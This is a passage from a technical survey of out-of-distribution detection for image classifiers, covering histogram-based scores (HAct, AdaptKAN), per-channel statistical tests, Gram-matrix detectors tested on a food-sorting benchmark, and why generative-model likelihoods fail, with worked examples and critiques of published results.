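Suppose a layer receives the features 2, 0 and 1 and scores two classes. The truck weights are 1, 3 and −1, and the bus weights are −0.5, 1 and 3. Multiplying each feature by its weight and dropping the sign gives 2, 0 and 1 for truck and 1, 0 and 3 for bus. A cut-off of 0.5 removes the zeros and leaves 1, 1, 2 and 3. In bins centred on 1, 2 and 3, the histogram is 50%, 25% and 25% of the four remaining products. The formula divides by all six products, so its bars need rescaling to add up to 100%. The histogram no longer shows which feature or class a product came from, or whether it counted for or against the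 class.

Mondal and Sundaramoorthi compare histograms using the *Wasserstein distance*, the least work needed to turn one histogram into the other, where work is the share moved times the number of bins it moves. The network labels the example image "bus" because the bus logit, 2, is higher than the truck logit, 1, so the image's histogram is compared with that of a typical bus. If a typical bus had the histogram 25%, 50%, 25%, a quarter of the total would have to move one bin, giving a Wasserstein distance of 0.25. If it had 25%, 25%, 50%, a quarter would have to move two bins, giving a distance of 0.5. A bin-by-bin comparison would give the same difference in both cases.

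The typical histogram of a class c comes from the training images that the network assigns to c:

h̄_c = the histogram h with the smallest sum of D(h, h(x)) over those images

where D is the Wasserstein distance. This kind of average is a *Wasserstein barycenter*. In its usual form, which minimizes squared distances, the average of a spike at 1 and a spike at 3 is a spike at 2. Averaging the bars instead would give two half-height spikes at 1 and 3, a shape that neither image had.

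For a new image x with predicted class c, the score is D(h̄_c, h(x)). HAct usually monitors several layers and raises an alarm if the distance in any layer exceeds that layer's threshold. In ResNet-50 it uses the classification layer and the convolutional layer before it. A convolutional layer can produce billions of products, so Mondal and Sundaramoorthi use only one channel in 32. The computation then takes 90 milliseconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

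### AdaptKAN: one histogram per feature

A *Kolmogorov–Arnold network* learns a curve for each connection between units, whereas an ordinary network learns a single weight. Each curve covers only a limited range of inputs, and the right range changes during training. In *Automatic Grid Updates for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks using Layer Histograms*, Moody and Usevitch (2025) describe AdaptKAN, which keeps a running histogram of every input to a layer to widen or narrow these ranges automatically. They then noticed that the same histograms could detect unfamiliar inputs, and that the method also works with other kinds of network.

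For feature j, let P_j(x_j) be the share of training values that fell into the same bin as the new image's value x_j. With N features, the average log probability is

L(x) = (1/N) [log P_1(x_1) + … + log P_N(x_N)]

A low L(x) means that many of the image's values are rare in training, so the suspicion score is −L(x).

This formula treats the features as if they were independent, which can hide an obvious anomaly. Suppose a network has only two features, one for handlebars and one for pedals, and each is either 0 or 1. Half the training images show bicycles, with both features at 1, and half show trucks, with both at 0. A new image shows a kick scooter, which has handlebars but no pedals, so its features are (1, 0). This combination never occurred in training. But the handlebar feature was 1 in half the training images and the pedal feature was 0 in half of them, so

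L(1, 0) = (log 0.5 + log 0.5) / 2 = log 0.5

A bicycle and a truck also get exactly log 0.5. The detector cannot identify the scooter as new because it stores only the *marginal distributions*, which show how often each feature takes each value regardless of the other features.

Moody and Usevitch acknowledge that marginals cannot fully describe the training data. They accept this limitation because a table of all combinations would be impossibly large. ResNet-18, a small standard network, produces 512 final features. Histograms of these features with 200 bins each require about 100,000 counts. Even with only two bins per feature, a table of combinations would need 2^512 cells, which is a 155-digit number. Nearly all of the cells would stay empty, so almost every new photograph would look unfamiliar.

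A histogram of the values within each image would detect the scooter. If all the weights were 1 and there were no cut-off, every training image would have either all its values at 1 or all at 0, while the scooter has one of each. But pooling the values discards which feature each one came from. If every training image had the features (1, 0), an image with (0, 1) would have the same pooled histogram, though AdaptKAN would detect that both values were new. HAct's real weights differ between features, which makes such matches less likely but still possible.

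### HAct's near-perfect results

Mondal and Sundaramoorthi tested HAct with ImageNet as familiar data and iNaturalist, Textures, and the scene collections SUN and Places as unfamiliar data. They report an average FPR95 of 0.03% with ResNet-50, compared with 20.70% for the next best method. They report 0.08% with MobileNet-v2, a lighter network, compared with 29.60% for the next best method. If these numbers are right, HAct with ResNet-50 misses about three unfamiliar images in 10,000, and the standard ImageNet test is essentially solved.

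One good reason to doubt this is that Mondal and Sundaramoorthi chose the cut-off for small products by its results on the same four test sets that they report. An operator who doesn't know what unfamiliar images to expect can't do that. The choice mattered a lot for MobileNet-v2, where the average FPR95 ranged from 0.08% to almost 29% as they varied the cut-offs for the two convolutional layers. It mattered less for ResNet-50, where the FPR95 was 23% with no cut-off on the convolutional layer but 0.03% with each of three cut-offs from 0.0001 to 0.01. So tuning on the test sets probably doesn't fully explain the ResNet-50 result.

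They also don't explain how they set the layers' thresholds together. The combined detector raises an alarm when any layer does, so if each of two layers accepts 95% of familiar images, the detector may accept as few as 90%. An FPR95 computed at such a setting would look better than it should.

HAct did much worse on a smaller test. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi trained a small network on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and used the other two, deer and ships, as unfamiliar images. With the classification layer alone, the FPR95 was 82.25%. Adding a convolutional layer cut it to 28% with all channels, 24% with every second channel, and 42% with one channel in 16.

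The weakness of the small network could explain part of the gap between 24% and 0.03%, but the tests also differ in a way that favours the larger network. In the CIFAR-10 test, all the photographs come from the same collection, so the detector has to recognize the new classes by their content. The ImageNet test compares photographs from different collections, which may also differ in resolution, compression or framing. A detector that responded to those differences could separate the collections almost perfectly without recognizing any new class. It is only a conjecture that HAct does this. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi report no test of HAct on pictures of ImageNet classes from another source, which would be an obvious way to check.

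No independent team appears to have published a replication. Both HAct authors later worked with Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025) on a different detector, described in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The paper's main comparisons on unfamiliar classes include many older detectors but not HAct, which would be the obvious method to beat if its errors were really close to zero. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the new detector has an average FPR95 of 35.8% across eight unfamiliar sets. These seem harder than HAct's four, since one version of ASH had an FPR95 of 23% on the four sets and 36% on the eight. Until someone reproduces the 0.03%, the CIFAR-10 result is a safer guide to what HAct can do.

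### AdaptKAN's results

The evidence for AdaptKAN's histograms is more ordinary and easier to believe. Moody and Usevitch tested them on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 parts of OpenOOD v1.5, using features from the benchmark's ResNet-18 networks. They tried the histograms alone and combined with the softmax score, which they gave a weight of 0.1, but did not test a complete AdaptKAN network as a detector. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over three trained networks. "Trained KANs" is an earlier detector that needs extra training and stores many more parameters.

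| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| Histograms | 88.9 | 95.1 | 68.3 | 86.6 |
| Histograms and softmax | 89.1 | 95.2 | 75.3 | 88.2 |
| Trained KANs | 91.0 | 95.7 | 77.2 | 86.6 |

The histograms are good at detecting far-OOD images but bad at detecting near-OOD ones when the network has 100 classes. With CIFAR-100 as familiar data, the histograms alone had an AUROC of 97% for handwritten digits and for house numbers, but 64% for CIFAR-10 and 65% for the scenes in Places365. The benchmark counts Places365 as far-OOD, so the far-OOD average doesn't show how poorly the histograms detect these ordinary photographs.

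One would expect this if everyday photographs combine familiar features in new ways, as the scooter does, while digits produce values that are rare for individual features. The histograms also pool all the classes, so with 100 classes, a value that would be strange for a truck is more likely to be normal for something else. Moody and Usevitch did not test either explanation, but both fit the much better near-OOD result on CIFAR-10.

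They describe their results as state of the art. On CIFAR-100, the combination with softmax has the highest overall average in their table, 83.9% against 83.4% for trained KANs, but that average covers four far-OOD sets and only two near-OOD ones. If near and far counted equally, trained KANs would be ahead by about 0.1 points. Both differences are smaller than the variation between the three networks. On CIFAR-10, trained KANs are ahead overall by about one point. The main advantage of the histograms is that they come close to trained KANs without additional training.

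### What averaging a channel discards

Like DAVIS, the method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is meant to recover evidence that a network loses when it averages each channel's map. A channel that has learned to detect wheels should respond strongly in the few places where a wheel appears. An unfamiliar image may instead cause weak responses across the whole map. Wan and colleagues show a channel whose average is 1.15 for both a familiar and an unfamiliar image, although only the familiar one has a strong peak.

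Their score compares the maximum of each channel's map with its mean, and averages the result over all channels:

familiarity(x) = average over channels of [maximum / (mean + ε)]²

For example, a channel with activations 4, 0, 0 and 0 has a mean of 1 and a maximum of 4, while a channel with activations 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a mean and maximum of 1. With ε = 1, the value Wan and colleagues use, the first channel contributes (4/2)² = 4 and the second contributes (1/2)² = 0.25. This ε is not small next to a mean of 1.15, although they describe it as a small constant that keeps the division stable. Because of ε, the score depends on a channel's overall strength as well as on how peaked it is.

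Wan and colleagues designed the score to supplement other detectors. For example, they combine it with energy by raising each to a power that sets its weight, then multiplying the two. They choose the weights using familiar images corrupted with noise and blur as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones. This is fairer than HAct's approach of tuning on the test sets. But it also favors weights that make the detector flag blurry pictures of known classes, which an operator may want the classifier to handle.

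With MobileNet-v2 on ImageNet, adding the score to energy cut the average FPR95 from 62% to 34%. Most of the improvement came from particular datasets, with FPR95 falling from 58% to 12% on Textures but only from 69% to 55% on Places. Wan and colleagues suggest that a texture excites a channel weakly everywhere, which gives the channel a normal average but no peak. Scenes contain objects, so they probably produce more peaks. Adding the score to ReAct made detection on Places slightly worse.

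These results also bear on HAct, because Wan and colleagues used the same type of network and the same four unfamiliar sets. HAct's convolutional histogram also includes activations from before the averaging step. Wan and colleagues' best combination, with ASH, had an average FPR95 of 29.9%, compared with 35.7% for ASH alone. HAct also uses the weights and more layers, so the comparison does not refute it. Still, in this experiment, adding the information that averaging discards lowered ASH's FPR95 by about six points, far less than the reduction needed to reach HAct's 0.08%.

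### A statistical test for each channel

AdaptKAN averages evidence from all features equally, so hundreds of normal values can hide a few very strange ones. In *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) treat the problem as a series of statistical tests. They reduce each channel's map to its maximum, then compare that maximum with the maxima from training images of the predicted class. This gives a *p-value*, the probability that a familiar image would produce a value at least as extreme. Both unusually high and unusually low values count as extreme.

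The next step combines the channels of a layer, and there are two standard ways to do this. With m p-values sorted from smallest to largest, q_(1) to q_(m), the *Simes test* uses

min over i of [q_(i) × m / i]

and the *Fisher test* uses

−2 (log q_1 + … + log q_m)

The Simes test is good at finding a few extreme values, and the Fisher test is good at finding weak evidence spread over many. Suppose four channels have p-values of 0.01, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90. The Simes test gives a combined p-value of 0.04, from the first channel alone. The Fisher test gives about 0.14 if the channels are independent, because the three normal channels weaken the evidence from the first. If all four p-values are instead 0.10, Simes gives 0.10 and Fisher about 0.02.

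Haroush and colleagues got the best results of the arrangements they tried by using Simes across the channels of a layer and Fisher across the layers. Channels and layers are not really independent, so the researchers get the final p-value by comparing the combined result with those for real familiar images, which have the same dependencies, rather than relying on the textbook formulas.

Across 18 combinations of network, familiar set and unfamiliar set, the method's average FPR95 was 3.6%, compared with 5.1% for a detector based on Gram matrices, 13.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 53.3% for softmax. Its worst result was 16.3%, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar set. These results are not comparable with AdaptKAN's, because this benchmark leaves out the difficult pairing of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, on which AdaptKAN's histograms did badly.

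Replacing the maximum of each map with its mean raised the average FPR95 from 3.6% to 8.9%, which supports Wan and colleagues' claim that averaging loses evidence. Using several layers mattered even more, as the best single-layer version had an FPR95 of 35%. HAct's results on CIFAR-10 also improved greatly with a second layer, so the benefit of adding layers may be a more dependable lesson from HAct than its ImageNet numbers. Most of the channels could be removed with little loss, since keeping a random tenth of them raised the FPR95 only to 4.8%.

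A p-value also lets the operator choose a false-alarm rate in advance. To guarantee the rate, Haroush and colleagues calibrate the last step on familiar images that the network did not train on. For a test against every known class, the chance of flagging a familiar image is then at most the chosen level, say 5%. Their main benchmark runs used only training images, so the guarantee does not apply to those runs, but detection results were similar in a separate experiment with held-out images.

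The faster version tests only the predicted class, and its guarantee is weaker because that class may be wrong. For a classifier that is right 95% of the time, a nominal level of 5% guarantees only that the false alarm rate stays below 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05, or about 9.8%. Some of these alarms would be useful because they flag familiar images that the classifier mislabeled. Neither guarantee limits how many unfamiliar images the detector misses. Haroush and colleagues point out that no test can be the most sensitive to every kind of unfamiliar image.

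Testing against a single class solves the scooter problem. If the network labels the scooter "bicycle", the detector compares its pedal feature only with those of bicycles, none of which has a value of 0. But features can also occur together within a class. Suppose half the bicycle photographs are side views that show both pedals and a chain, and the other half are front views that show neither. A child's tricycle has pedals but no chain. Each value is normal for a bicycle, so testing each channel separately will not flag the tricycle, however carefully the last step is calibrated. To catch it, a detector has to record which features occur together, as Gram matrices do for pairs of channels.

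## Texture statistics and Gram matrices

Texture is the fine repeating pattern of a surface such as bark or woven cloth. An old way to describe it is to record which values occur together. The *grey-level co-occurrence matrix*, which dates from the 1970s, does this for pairs of pixels separated by a chosen offset, such as "one pixel to the right". The entry in row a and column b is the number of times that a pixel of grey level a has a pixel of grey level b at that offset.

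Suppose every row of a 4-by-4 image reads 0, 1, 0, 1, where 0 is black and 1 is white, so the image shows narrow vertical stripes. Each row contains three side-by-side pairs, (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the whole image has 12 such pairs. A second image has rows that read 0, 0, 1, 1, so its left half is black and its right half is white.

| Left pixel, right pixel | Stripes | Halves |
|---|---|---|
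| 0, 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0, 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 1, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |

Both images have eight black and eight white pixels, so their grey-level histograms are identical, but every pair count differs. A common summary of the matrix is *contrast*, the average squared difference between the two grey levels in a pair. It is 1 for the stripes and 4/12, or 0.33, for the halves. With the offset "one pixel down", the two images have the same counts, six (0, 0) pairs and six (1, 1) pairs, because every column has a single colour.

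*Local binary patterns* compare each pixel with its eight neighbours. A neighbour counts as 1 if it is at least as bright as the centre and 0 otherwise, and the eight digits form a code between 0 and 255. If the centre is 50 and the neighbours, read clockwise, are 60, 70, 40, 30, 20, 45, 55 and 80, the code is 11000011, or 195. A histogram of the codes describes the image. Brightening every pixel by the same amount leaves the codes unchanged but moves the counts in a co-occurrence matrix to different cells.

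An operator can turn either measure into a detector by computing it for familiar images and flagging new images with unusual values. Neither measure needs a trained network. Researchers also use such measures to look for traces that attacks leave in the pixels. However, they describe surfaces better than objects. For example, a truck and a bus are both mostly smooth painted metal, so statistics on pairs of neighbouring pixels do little to distinguish them.

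### From pixels to channels

The channels of a trained network respond to larger and more specific patterns, such as spokes or fur. A *Gram matrix* records which of these patterns occur at the same places. At each position s in a layer's maps, the n channels give a vector of activations f(s). Multiplying this vector by its own transpose gives an n-by-n table, in which the entry for channels i and j is f_i(s) × f_j(s). This product is large only if both channels are strongly active at s. The Gram matrix is the sum of these tables over all P positions:

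G = f(1) f(1)ᵀ + f(2) f(2)ᵀ + … + f(P) f(P)ᵀ

A diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is the sum of one channel's squared activations. An off-diagonal entry measures how strongly two channels are active at the same places. The formula does not subtract each channel's average first, so this measure is not quite a correlation. Two channels that are active everywhere have a large entry even if neither predicts where the other is strongest.

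Suppose one channel responds to wire spokes and another to round rims, and each map has four positions.

| Image and channel | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, spokes | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bicycle, rims | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| New image, spokes | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New image, rims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

For the bicycle, position 1 contributes a table with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), and position 3 contributes one with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). The other two positions contribute nothing, so the Gram matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). The new image, which might show a wire fence beside some dinner plates, has a Gram matrix with rows (5, 0) and (0, 5).

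In both images, each channel takes the values 0, 0, 1 and 2, so a detector that examines the channels separately cannot tell them apart. The off-diagonal entry of the Gram matrix falls from 4 to 0, which shows that spokes and rims no longer occur together.

Summing over positions discards where each feature occurs, so very different pictures can have equal Gram matrices. This makes Gram matrices useful for copying a style without copying a scene. In 2016, Gatys and colleagues used them to give one image the textures and patterns of another.

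### Checking each entry against its normal range

Sastry and Oore (2020), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices*, built a detector by comparing these entries with the ranges they take in training. For each class c, they collect the training images that the network assigns to c and record the smallest and largest value of every entry in every layer. The deviation of an entry in a new image of predicted class c is

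- 0, if the value lies between the minimum and the maximum
- (minimum − value) / |minimum|, if it is too low
- (value − maximum) / |maximum|, if it is too high

If the entry for spokes and rims ranged from 3 to 6 among training bicycles, the new image above would have a deviation of (3 − 0)/3 = 1. The bicycle, with a value of 4, would have none.

Adding up the deviations in a layer gives δ_l. Layers differ in size, so the detector divides each δ_l by its average over familiar images that were not in the training set, and then adds up the layers:

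score(x) = δ_1(x) / average δ_1 + δ_2(x) / average δ_2 + … + δ_L(x) / average δ_L

As with a channel's average, many tiny activations can give an entry the same value as one strong one. Sastry and Oore therefore also compute *higher-order* Gram matrices, which raise each activation to the power p before multiplying and take the p-th root at the end:

entry (i, j) of order p = [sum over s of f_i(s)^p × f_j(s)^p]^(1/p)

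They use every order from 1 to 10. Suppose two channels both have activations of 0.5 at 16 positions in one image, and activations of 2 at a single position in another. The first-order entry is 4 for both images. The entry for the weak, widespread pattern falls to 1 at order 2 and 0.33 at order 10, while the entry for the strong, local pattern stays at 4. As p grows, the entry approaches the largest product of the two channels' activations at any position, so a high order works much like the channel maximum that Haroush and colleagues used, but for pairs of channels.

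Using a separate range for each entry partly reintroduces the problem Gram matrices were meant to solve. The tricycle from the previous section has pedals but no chain, while bicycle photographs show both or neither. The entries for pedals, chains and the pair therefore range from zero to some maximum. The tricycle has a normal value for pedals and zero for the other two, so all three entries fall within their ranges and the detector misses it. A pair's entry helps only when it stays within a narrow range across the class, as it would if every bicycle photograph showed spokes and rims together.

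The ranges also depend on the most extreme training images. Each additional image can only widen a range, so a single odd photograph can hide later anomalies. DEEL's *Gram method*, which documents a software version of the detector, replaces the minimum and maximum with quantiles, so that a chosen share of training values falls outside the range. Its developers report better detection, but only on two small tests, one with handwritten digits and one with CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

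### How much do the pairs contribute?

A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries in its Gram matrix. With 1,000 classes, ten orders and two limits for each entry, the detector would have to store about 2.6 billion numbers for that layer. Sastry and Oore instead check only the sum of each row, which takes about 10 million numbers. They report that this changed detection rates by less than half a percentage point. But a row sum combines a channel's own strength with all of its pairings, so the detector can miss the absence of one pairing if another entry in the row rises.

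The published results are weak evidence that individual pairs of channels matter. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, an earlier version of the paper, Sastry and Oore (2019) tested the matrix's diagonal entries, which contain no information about pairs, separately from the off-diagonal ones. Across 24 combinations of network, familiar set and unfamiliar set, the average FPR95 was 4.6% with only the diagonal entries, 4.4% with only the off-diagonal ones and 4.3% with both.

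Pairs of channels helped more when the detector measured deviations from each class's average instead of its range. The off-diagonal entries then had an average FPR95 of 9.9%, compared with 13.4% for the diagonal. Both results are worse than those with the range, so this doesn't show that the best version of the detector needs pairs. Its success on these tests probably comes more from using strong activations from many layers, an approach that also helped Haroush and colleagues.

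### The original results

When the detector first appeared, its results on far-OOD images were among the best. In the same 24 combinations, it had the lowest FPR95 in 15, tied for the lowest in 6 and came second in 3. Its main competitors, the methods of Liang and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues, had an advantage because Sastry and Oore tuned them on samples of the unfamiliar images, while the Gram detector used only familiar images. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the Gram detector accepted 2.4% of house numbers and 0.4% of LSUN scenes as familiar.

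The Gram detector was much less useful for near-OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as familiar data and CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar data, the same network accepted 67% of the unfamiliar images, about the same as with the softmax score. The Gram detector's AUROC was worse, at 79.0% against 86.4% for the softmax score.

Some of the far-OOD tests were also easier than they look. The LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images had been shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images, and Zhang and colleagues exclude these shrunken sets from their benchmark because obvious artefacts make detection trivial. Sastry and Oore's results support that decision. With the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the FPR95 was 0.4% for the shrunken LSUN images but 10.2% for images cropped from the same collection. Cropping also changes how much of a scene is visible, so artefacts may not explain the whole difference.

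When Sastry and Oore used one block of layers at a time, the early blocks separated the datasets much better than the late ones, which also suggests that the detector was responding to simple visual properties. An early layer can reveal that an image came from another collection, but it is less likely to distinguish a new kind of animal from a familiar one.

### A test on a sorting machine

A more recent benchmark removes many of these differences between collections. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed more than 3.1 million objects in 444 classes, mostly foods, for *ICONIC-444*. They used a prototype of an industrial sorting machine, in which objects slide down a chute and fall past a camera in front of a blue light. The camera, lighting and background are the same for food and foreign objects.

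Krumpl and colleagues defined four tasks, with 7 classes of almond products, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, and 324 classes of undamaged food. For each task, near-OOD images show foods outside its list of classes, and far-OOD images show non-food objects such as glass and stones. Two further groups contain images from outside datasets, including ImageNet and Textures, and synthetic images such as noise and solid colours. They compared 22 post-hoc detectors on two architectures, ResNet-18 and a compact transformer, and trained each network three times.

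The table gives the average FPR95 in percent for some of these detectors. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features lie from the main directions of variation in the training features.

| Detector | Near | Far | Outside datasets | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram | 35.74 | 19.75 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbour | 43.75 | 33.64 | 18.93 | 20.26 |
| ViM | 45.37 | 32.42 | 15.92 | 14.07 |
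| Mahalanobis | 48.23 | 36.92 | 20.35 | 23.74 |
| Energy | 59.77 | 48.57 | 55.54 | 53.80 |
| SCALE | 60.90 | 46.63 | 52.66 | 52.99 |
| Softmax | 68.81 | 60.65 | 57.20 | 62.36 |

The Gram detector ranked first of the 22 detectors in every column. Its 0.00% for outside datasets is its least surprising result, since a landscape photograph looks little like a small object in front of a blue light. The energy and softmax detectors still accepted more than half of these pictures. A classifier's confidence can evidently miss a difference that is obvious from colour and texture alone, so a Gram detector could be useful for detecting a broken camera or a corrupted file.

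The near-OOD and far-OOD results better show how well the Gram detector recognizes foreign objects, because the machine photographed those objects too. The detector substantially outperforms the others on these images, but its error rates are still high. Rejecting 5% of good food is usually too expensive for a sorting plant. When Krumpl and colleagues set the threshold to accept 99% of good items instead, the Gram detector accepted 55% of near-OOD and 37% of far-OOD images.

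Averages also hide classes that the detector mostly misses. On the almond task with ResNet-18, at the 95% threshold, it accepted 93.4% of rye flakes, 79.4% of blanched peanuts, 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts. Blanched peanuts look like almonds, but a person would easily recognize a wood pellet or a cigarette butt. An almond processor that needs to detect wood pellets would get almost no protection from this detector, although it ranked first.

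CLIP did far worse on the almond task. Even after Krumpl and colleagues tuned its class descriptions, it labelled only 35% of the almond products correctly. The MCM score had an AUROC of 44% on near-OOD images and 23% on images from outside datasets, which means that unfamiliar images usually scored as more familiar than the known ones. CLIP was trained on images from the web, where photographs from a sorting machine are rare, so the almond images were probably the unfamiliar ones for CLIP.

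### Why the ranking changes on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues tested 19 post-hoc detectors on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The Gram detector ranked 16th for both near-OOD and far-OOD images, with AUROCs of 61.7% and 79.7%, compared with 76.0% and 85.2% for plain softmax. ASH ranked first in both groups, with 78.2% and 95.7%, but did badly on the sorting-machine images.

Krumpl and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences between the photographs. Theirs show one object against a constant background, while ImageNet photographs vary widely in background, framing and lighting. They argue that uniform photographs give each class a compact set of features, so an unusual value stands out. Varied photographs require a much wider normal range.

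Their measurements fit this account. The distance between classes, relative to the spread within them, was 3.67 for the 324-class food task and 1.31 for ImageNet. Pixel brightness also varied less. However, the class distances were measured on features from the layer just before classification, while the Gram detector uses many layers and works best with early ones. The networks also differed, with a ResNet-18 used for the food images and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

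The four sorting tasks partly test whether uniform pictures explain the ranking, because all four use the same camera and background. The lead of the feature-based detectors over activation shaping and softmax shrank from the almond task to the 324-class task, where activation-shaping methods began to outperform Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbour and ViM. The number and variety of classes therefore matter as well as the background. The Gram detector kept its lead on all four tasks, so these class differences explain the other detectors' fall on ImageNet better than its own.

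The network's training also affects how the detectors rank on the same images. Krumpl and colleagues trained a small ConvNeXt on the almond task, both from scratch and after pretraining on ImageNet. Pretraining raised the Gram detector's FPR95 on far-OOD images from 22% to 40%. With a larger pretrained ConvNeXt, ViM had a much lower FPR95 than the Gram detector on both near-OOD images (23% against 37%) and far-OOD images (22% against 42%). The Gram detector therefore does not always rank first, even when the photographs are uniform.

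A shortage of training images for the ranges is a less likely explanation, because the almond task has about 1,300 training images per class and the 324-class task has about 900, compared with about 1,200 for ImageNet.

Differences in the software may account for some of the gap. Krumpl and colleagues ran a modified implementation of the Gram detector but took the ImageNet results for their comparison from the earlier benchmark. In that benchmark, the Gram detector also had low AUROCs on CIFAR-10, with 58.7% on near-OOD images and 71.7% on far-OOD images. Sastry and Oore had reported 79.0% for CIFAR-100, one of the two near-OOD sets, and 99.5% for house numbers, one of the four far-OOD sets. The networks and the other test sets differ, but the code could also have caused a drop this large.

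Nearest-neighbour distance is clearer evidence that the data matter, because no such discrepancy affects it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it was the best post-hoc detector for near-OOD images on CIFAR-10 but only 15th on ImageNet. A fair comparison for the Gram detector would run the same code and the same kind of network on both sets of images. Photographing the same almonds against cluttered backgrounds would then show how much of the detector's lead depends on the blue light.

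## Scores from generative models

Gram matrices record which features occur together, but only two at a time. A *generative model* is meant to learn how all the pixel values in familiar images vary together, well enough to produce new images of the same kind. It does not need class labels. Many generative models can also compute a *probability density* p(x), or likelihood, for any image x. Density is probability per unit of space, as population density is people per square kilometre. The obvious detector flags images with low density:

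score(x) = −log p(x)

Two types of model compute this number directly. An *autoregressive* model such as PixelCNN++ goes through the image in a fixed order and predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones. Multiplying the probabilities that it gave to the actual values yields the probability of the whole image. A *normalizing flow* such as Glow learns a reversible function f that turns familiar images into vectors with a simple bell-shaped distribution p_z. The density is then

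log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second term corrects for how much f stretches the space around x.

Researchers usually report likelihood in *bits per dimension*, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values in the image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Three bits per dimension, for example, means the model assigned the actual values a typical probability of 1/8 each.

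### House numbers

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this detector can fail on images that look nothing like the training data. They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing. The numbers are average bits per dimension.

| Training data | Held-out familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
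|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a difference of 1.075 bits in each makes a typical house number about 2^3300 times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The whole distribution of likelihoods was higher for the house numbers, so a few odd images do not explain the result. PixelCNN and a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds it, had the same problem. Averaging five Glow models did not fix it. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs.

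In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured an AUROC of 8% for the same pair of datasets. Reversing the score would raise this to 92%, but the reversed detector would accept random noise, which the original score separated perfectly from CIFAR-10.

### Why simple images get high likelihoods

A likelihood also measures how well the model could compress an image, and simple images compress well. Serrà and colleagues showed this by averaging random noise over larger and larger blocks until the image had a single colour. The likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model rose at each step. Across a dozen datasets, the likelihood also had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with the image's file size after ordinary lossless compression, so file size would have been almost as good a detector as the neural network.

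Most of an image's likelihood comes from predicting pixels from their neighbours, which is easy in a smooth wall or an empty background, whatever the picture shows. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.85 between an image's likelihood under a Fashion-MNIST model and its share of black pixels. Images of handwritten digits have more black background than images of clothes, which raises their likelihood.

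Nalisnick and colleagues suggest a related explanation based on variance. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average pixel values, but the pixels of house numbers vary less around them. If a model's density is highest near the average image, a dataset whose pixels stay closer to the average gets a higher likelihood. Consistent with this explanation, moving the pixels of any image towards mid-grey raised its likelihood. Their derivation is approximate and covers only a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, but that version also gave house numbers higher likelihoods.

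### Dense regions with almost no probability

A region can have a very high probability density and still contain almost none of the total probability, just as the most densely populated building in a country can house only a tiny fraction of its people. In high-dimensional spaces, this happens even with the simplest distributions.

In a standard Gaussian with D = 3,072 dimensions, the coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The density at a point x is proportional to exp(−|x|²/2), where |x| is the distance from the centre, so it is highest at the centre. But |x|² is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so a random draw is usually about √3072, or 55.4, from the centre. The standard deviation of this distance is only about 0.7, so almost all draws lie in a thin shell.

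The density at the centre is e^1536, or about 10^667, times the density in the shell. Even so, the chance that a draw falls less than half the usual distance from the centre is below 10^−424. This is because halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2^3072, or about 10^925, which is far more than the higher density can make up for.

This could explain why a model that gives simple images a high likelihood never produces them. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* describes how the same mismatch can arise when data lie close to a low-dimensional surface. In an invented two-dimensional example, 99.99% of the probability covers a square of area 1, and the other 0.01% covers a strip of area 0.000001. The strip has 100 times the density of the square, but only one sample in 10,000 lands on it.

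### Correcting the likelihood

Ren and colleagues correct for easy backgrounds with a second model of the same type. They train it on familiar images in which they have replaced a share of the pixels, usually 10% to 20%, with random values. This is supposed to destroy the objects but leave the general statistics of the background. With its sign reversed, their *likelihood ratio* is

score(x) = log p_background(x) − log p(x)

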